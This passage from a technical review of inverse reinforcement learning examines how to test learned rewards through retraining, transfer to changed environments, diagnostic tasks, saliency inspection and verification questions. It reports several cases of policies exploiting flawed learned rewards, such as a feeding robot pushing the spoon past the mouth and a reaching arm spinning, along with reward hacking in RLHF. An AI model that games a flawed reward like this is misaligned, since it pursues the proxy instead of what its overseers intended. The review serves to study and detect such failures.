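| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The correlation ranks the five rewards in the same order as the retraining test, so in this case they could have been ranked without retraining. On average, the true reward was 2.15 for the starting model, 4.41 for the new policies and 4.55 for the experts. The new policies recovered about 94% of the experts' gain over the starting model, slightly less than the 96 to 99% that Beigi and colleagues state.

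This success is less surprising than it looks. The experts' training included a penalty for departing from the starting model π₀. If the expert π_E is optimal under this penalty, we can rearrange the earlier formula for such policies to get its reward for a prompt x:

R(x, y) = (1/β) log [π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

where y is the response and c(x) does not affect which response is best. The model's response does not influence the next prompt, so each decision has only one step, and the difficulty of separating immediate from later rewards disappears. If we put this formula back into the same training problem, with the same penalty and starting model, the best policy is π_E again. The experiment therefore mainly tests how accurately the network estimated the ratio between two known policies. A weaker penalty would be a harder test, because the new policy would move towards responses that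 are rare in the data.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the same pairs of responses without a separate reward, did slightly better, with a true reward of 4.52. But Beigi and colleagues want an explicit reward so that they can find and remove the parts of it that encourage reward hacking.

### What a successful retraining leaves open

A successful retraining shows that one algorithm found a good policy under particular conditions. The algorithm may have missed an error in the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward is mistakenly high at the end of a corridor, and reaching the end takes the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row. A policy that chooses at random gets there about once in a million runs. It has a 9% chance of getting there at least once in 100,000 runs, and will almost certainly get there in ten million.

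Stronger algorithms can therefore make a flawed reward more harmful. McKinney and colleagues describe a study by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which more capable policies sometimes earned more of a badly designed reward and less of the true one. The badly designed rewards were written by hand, but a learned reward can have the same kind of fault.

The number of retrainings matters too. If retraining succeeds with all three of three seeds, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If 50 independent retrainings all succeed, that limit falls to about 6%. Five policies trained on the same reward are not independent evidence about the method that learned it, so McKinney and colleagues also learned ten rewards for each budget.

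Training a new policy on the learned reward alone also doesn't reveal an error in the reward's scale. Such an error matters once the user adds another reward, as *rePIRL* proposes to do with a length penalty.

Finally, a reward can pass every retraining test in one environment for the wrong reason. The substitute reward of 0.9 for taking action 1 passes in the original fork with any competent algorithm, random seed and training length, but fails in the swapped fork.

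## Testing a learned reward under changed conditions

A changed environment can reveal faults that retraining in the original one misses. The transfer test extends the retraining test as follows:

1. Learn a reward in one environment, the source, and freeze it.
2. Change the dynamics, the agent's body or the layout to get a second environment, the target.
3. Train a new policy on the frozen reward in the target.
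4. Score the new policy by the true reward. Compare it with a policy that the same algorithm trains on the true reward in the target, with the source policy used unchanged, and with random behaviour.

The policy trained on the true reward shows roughly what score is achievable, so the gap between its score and that of the new policy estimates the regret. Comparing the new policy with the unchanged source policy shows whether learning a reward was any better than copying behaviour.

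The fork shows how a mild change and a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Suppose that in the target, each action in S has the other action's effect with probability q. The expert always took action 1, and the program learned the substitute reward of 0.9 for taking action 1. The table gives true returns.

| q | Best policy | Policy for the substitute reward | Copied policy | Random policy |
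|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

A researcher who tested only q = 0.3 would find no regret and a return 40% above random, but the copied policy would do equally well because action 1 is still best. The test can distinguish the substitute from the true reward only when q exceeds 0.5 and the best action changes.

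### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues ran the transfer experiments that later studies have reused most often. They started with the small random environments described earlier, where they could compute policies exactly, so imperfect training cannot explain why rewards defined on states and actions failed there.

For two larger tasks, they trained experts on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and hid that reward from the methods under test. In the first task, a point moves through a maze to a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall is on the left in the source and on the right in the target. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learns to run forwards. In the target, its two front legs are shrunk and disabled, so it has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

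The table gives average true returns over five runs. GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. The copied policy comes from Ho and Ermon's imitation method.

| What the target policy is based on | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
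| GAN-GCL reward on states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied source policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true reward. The reward that depended on both states and actions did slightly worse than the copied policy, because it encouraged the point to take its old route, which the wall now blocked.

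The state-only reward did less well on the ant, where it closed only about half the gap between the copied policy and the policy trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe their transferred rewards as producing optimal or near-optimal behaviour. If the ant's true reward includes a penalty for effort, as HalfCheetah's does, a state-only reward cannot represent it.

GAN-GCL is a weak baseline here. It scored only 460.6 on the unmodified ant, compared with 1,358.7 for Ho and Ermon's method and 1,537.9 for the expert, so its failure on the disabled ant provides little evidence about transfer. The two versions of AIRL are a better comparison because they differ only in the inputs to the reward.

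Two design choices probably helped AIRL. Its reward term was a weighted sum of its inputs, which has little capacity to encode a particular route, whereas GAN-GCL used a small neural network. The results therefore don't show that a more flexible reward on states would transfer as well. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the learner's previous 20 iterations, because a reward fitted only to the latest policy is hard to optimise from scratch.

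State-only AIRL did much worse in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, described earlier. New policies also did badly in the training maze, so the moved wall was not the main cause.

### Combining two training algorithms

Several later studies replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less experience, and found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these studies used SAC in the wrong place.

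They tested their recommended combination, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for learning the reward and SAC for training the new policy, on five transfers, with five seeds each. Three moved or added walls in the maze, one disabled the ant's front legs, and one doubled its leg length. In all five, the combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Yet SAC had made AIRL better at imitating experts in the source environments, so choosing between the two by imitation score would have selected the reward that transferred worse.

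When PPO also trained the new policy, the rewards learned with PPO did better than those learned with SAC in the simplest maze transfer, but much worse than the combination in the other transfers. Since the reward was the same, that shortfall must have come from the training in the target.

These results support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that a reward defined on states can transfer across changes in layout and body. Their description of AIRL allows any algorithm to train the learner, but the results suggest that the choice of algorithm affects whether the reward transfers.

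It is less clear why SAC learns worse rewards. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to SAC's entropy bonus. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to instability caused by reusing data from earlier policies. Their derivation assumes an algorithm that reweights old data by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which standard SAC does not do. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because SAC differs from PPO in both respects. The learner also trained for longer in the source mazes with PPO (5 million steps) than with SAC (1.5 million). A version of SAC with almost no entropy bonus, trained for equally long, would be a more informative comparison.

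The published procedure also doesn't make clear which reward the researchers transferred. Read literally, it transfers the discriminator's whole output, f − log π(a | s), instead of the state-only term g. The shaping term within f is harmless, but −log π(a | s) rewards the new policy for actions that the source policy rarely took. The code may differ from this description.

### Tasks with one cause of failure

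A poor score in the ant task can come from the reward, the training or a programming error. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) therefore designed *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks that each test one possible weakness. They scored the policy each method learned, not a policy retrained on a frozen reward, but the same tasks could be used for retraining.

- **RiskyPath** offers a safe route to a reward of 1, and a shortcut that leads to either the same reward or −100, with equal probability. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. Methods based on an early version of the maximum entropy model can get this wrong, because that version treats the expert as able to choose the lucky outcome.
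- **EarlyTerm** lets the agent end the episode early. Every step gives 1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second.
- **NoisyObs** adds 20 random numbers to the two coordinates that the agent needs.
- **InitShift** starts the learner in a part of a decision tree that the expert never visits.

The demonstrations in InitShift don't contain enough information for any method to learn which of the learner's options is better, so a failure there doesn't show that the algorithm is faulty. Preference comparisons could supply the missing information.

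In EarlyTerm, two implementations of Ho and Ermon's method matched the expert when continuing was right but did worse than random when stopping was right. A third had the opposite bias. The sign of the learned reward can cause this. If D is the discriminator's output, a reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive and favours long episodes, while log D is always negative and favours short ones. This bias can make a method look good even when its reward contains no information from the demonstrations. If a walking task ends when the robot falls, for example, a constant reward of 1 per step would train a policy to stay upright.

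Freire and colleagues averaged over 15 seeds and found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm. On a curve-following task, one version of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random. A baseline may therefore perform poorly because of its implementation rather than the method.

### Features that merely accompany success

A learned reward can depend on something that usually accompanies success but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. It describes a related problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right rather than collect the coin. A test on new levels cannot reveal this mistake if the coin is still on the right.

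Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such errors in rewards learned from preferences. They used three simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person, and a robot scratching an itch. They learned each reward from 52,326 comparisons of trajectories, using inputs that included everything needed to compute the true reward. The table gives averages over three seeds.

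| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

Poor training does not explain these results. In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the policy trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, for example, the first policy earned 45.0 and the second earned 3.4.

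The feeding robot shows how the error arises. In most trajectories in the data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed difference between their positions nearly always meant a smaller distance. The learned reward used the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the new policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Researchers should also report the true return, because the success rate of 60% on this task sounds much better than a return of −27.4 when 128.9 was achievable.

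In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement. When the inputs also included joint angles and speeds, the learned reward led the arm to fold up and spin. Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs step by step, and performance improved almost in proportion. This remedy requires the researcher to know which inputs are irrelevant.

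The environment in these experiments was the same before and after retraining, but the new policy reached states that the comparisons had barely covered. A transfer test also changes the environment, which adds a second cause of unfamiliar states. A researcher who finds high regret in the target environment should therefore first check whether the reward also fails in the source environment.

### Inspecting the reward directly

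Researchers can also look for such errors without training a policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input image affects the learned reward. They then altered the images by hand to test ideas drawn from the maps. They trained their neural networks on recorded steps labelled with the true rewards, which is easier than learning from demonstrations.

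In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the image from before the move, although applying the true rule requires using that image to locate the goal. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block by covering it. They confirmed this with the altered images. The network gave about 1 instead of 0 when the goal was removed, and about 0 instead of 1 when the agent covered one of two goals.

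Yet this faulty reward transferred well to an environment with two goals. Its outputs changed, but reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than not reaching one, and policies trained on it earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward. The error that the inspection found did no harm here, but Michaud and colleagues point out that it would be disastrous if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, because the learned reward would favour touching that object.

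In the video game Seaquest, the network mainly used the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a reward. The table shows the results after the researchers hid the display and trained new policies.

| Seaquest | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The return from the learned reward fell by 172, and the return from the true reward fell by 812. The learned reward's drop may therefore come from the harder task or from variation between training runs. Without training on the true reward in both versions, a researcher could easily mistake that drop for an effect of relying on the display.

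### Checking an agent with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions a person needs to put to an agent to check that its reward leads to the right behaviour. They compare the procedure to a driving test. In the simplest case, the agent plans perfectly, its reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the tester knows the true reward. If each state has one best action a⋆, the agent's weights w lead to the right behaviour exactly when

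w · [μ(s, a⋆) − μ(s, a)] > 0 for every state s and every other action a

Here μ(s, a) contains the discounted feature totals from taking a in s and acting correctly afterwards. Many of these inequalities usually follow from others, so the tester can check only the rest. In the original fork, the tester only has to ask which action the agent takes in S. The answer does not show what the agent would do in the swapped fork, so the tester needs a second question about that environment.

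Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments. The gambles that Amin and Singh used to learn rewards show how this can work when the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the true reward is scaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, and some state is worth 0.6. In one test environment, the agent can stay in that state forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability 0.55 and to the worst otherwise. In a second environment, the probability is 0.65. An agent with the correct reward stays in the first and gambles in the second, and any agent that does the same must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on this scale. Because a policy specifies a choice for every state, two policies are enough to test all the states.

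This proof applies only if the agent maximises one fixed reward and makes no planning errors. Brown and colleagues also tested approximate methods in grid worlds and a simulated driving task. An agent that only copies recorded actions could pass a test in the source environment and still fail in others.

### Reporting a transfer result

A reader needs to know how much the environment changed. The copied policy's loss in the target is a more informative measure than the distance a wall moved, because a small shift can block the only route and a large one can make no difference. If the copied policy still performs nearly as well as possible, as in the fork at q = 0.3, the change was too mild to show the value of a learned reward.

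The kind of change matters as much as its size. In their maze test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall but not the goal, so a reward for reaching one fixed location would pass. To test whether the learned reward follows the goal, a researcher would have to include the goal's position in the state and then move the goal.

As in the retraining test, a few seeds cannot rule out frequent failures. Even if all five of five independent runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 45%.

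More seeds do not make up for having only one target environment, since five runs in a maze with one new wall position test the same change five times. A researcher who tests many environments should report the worst loss as well as the average, because the average can be low even when the learned reward fails completely in a few of them.
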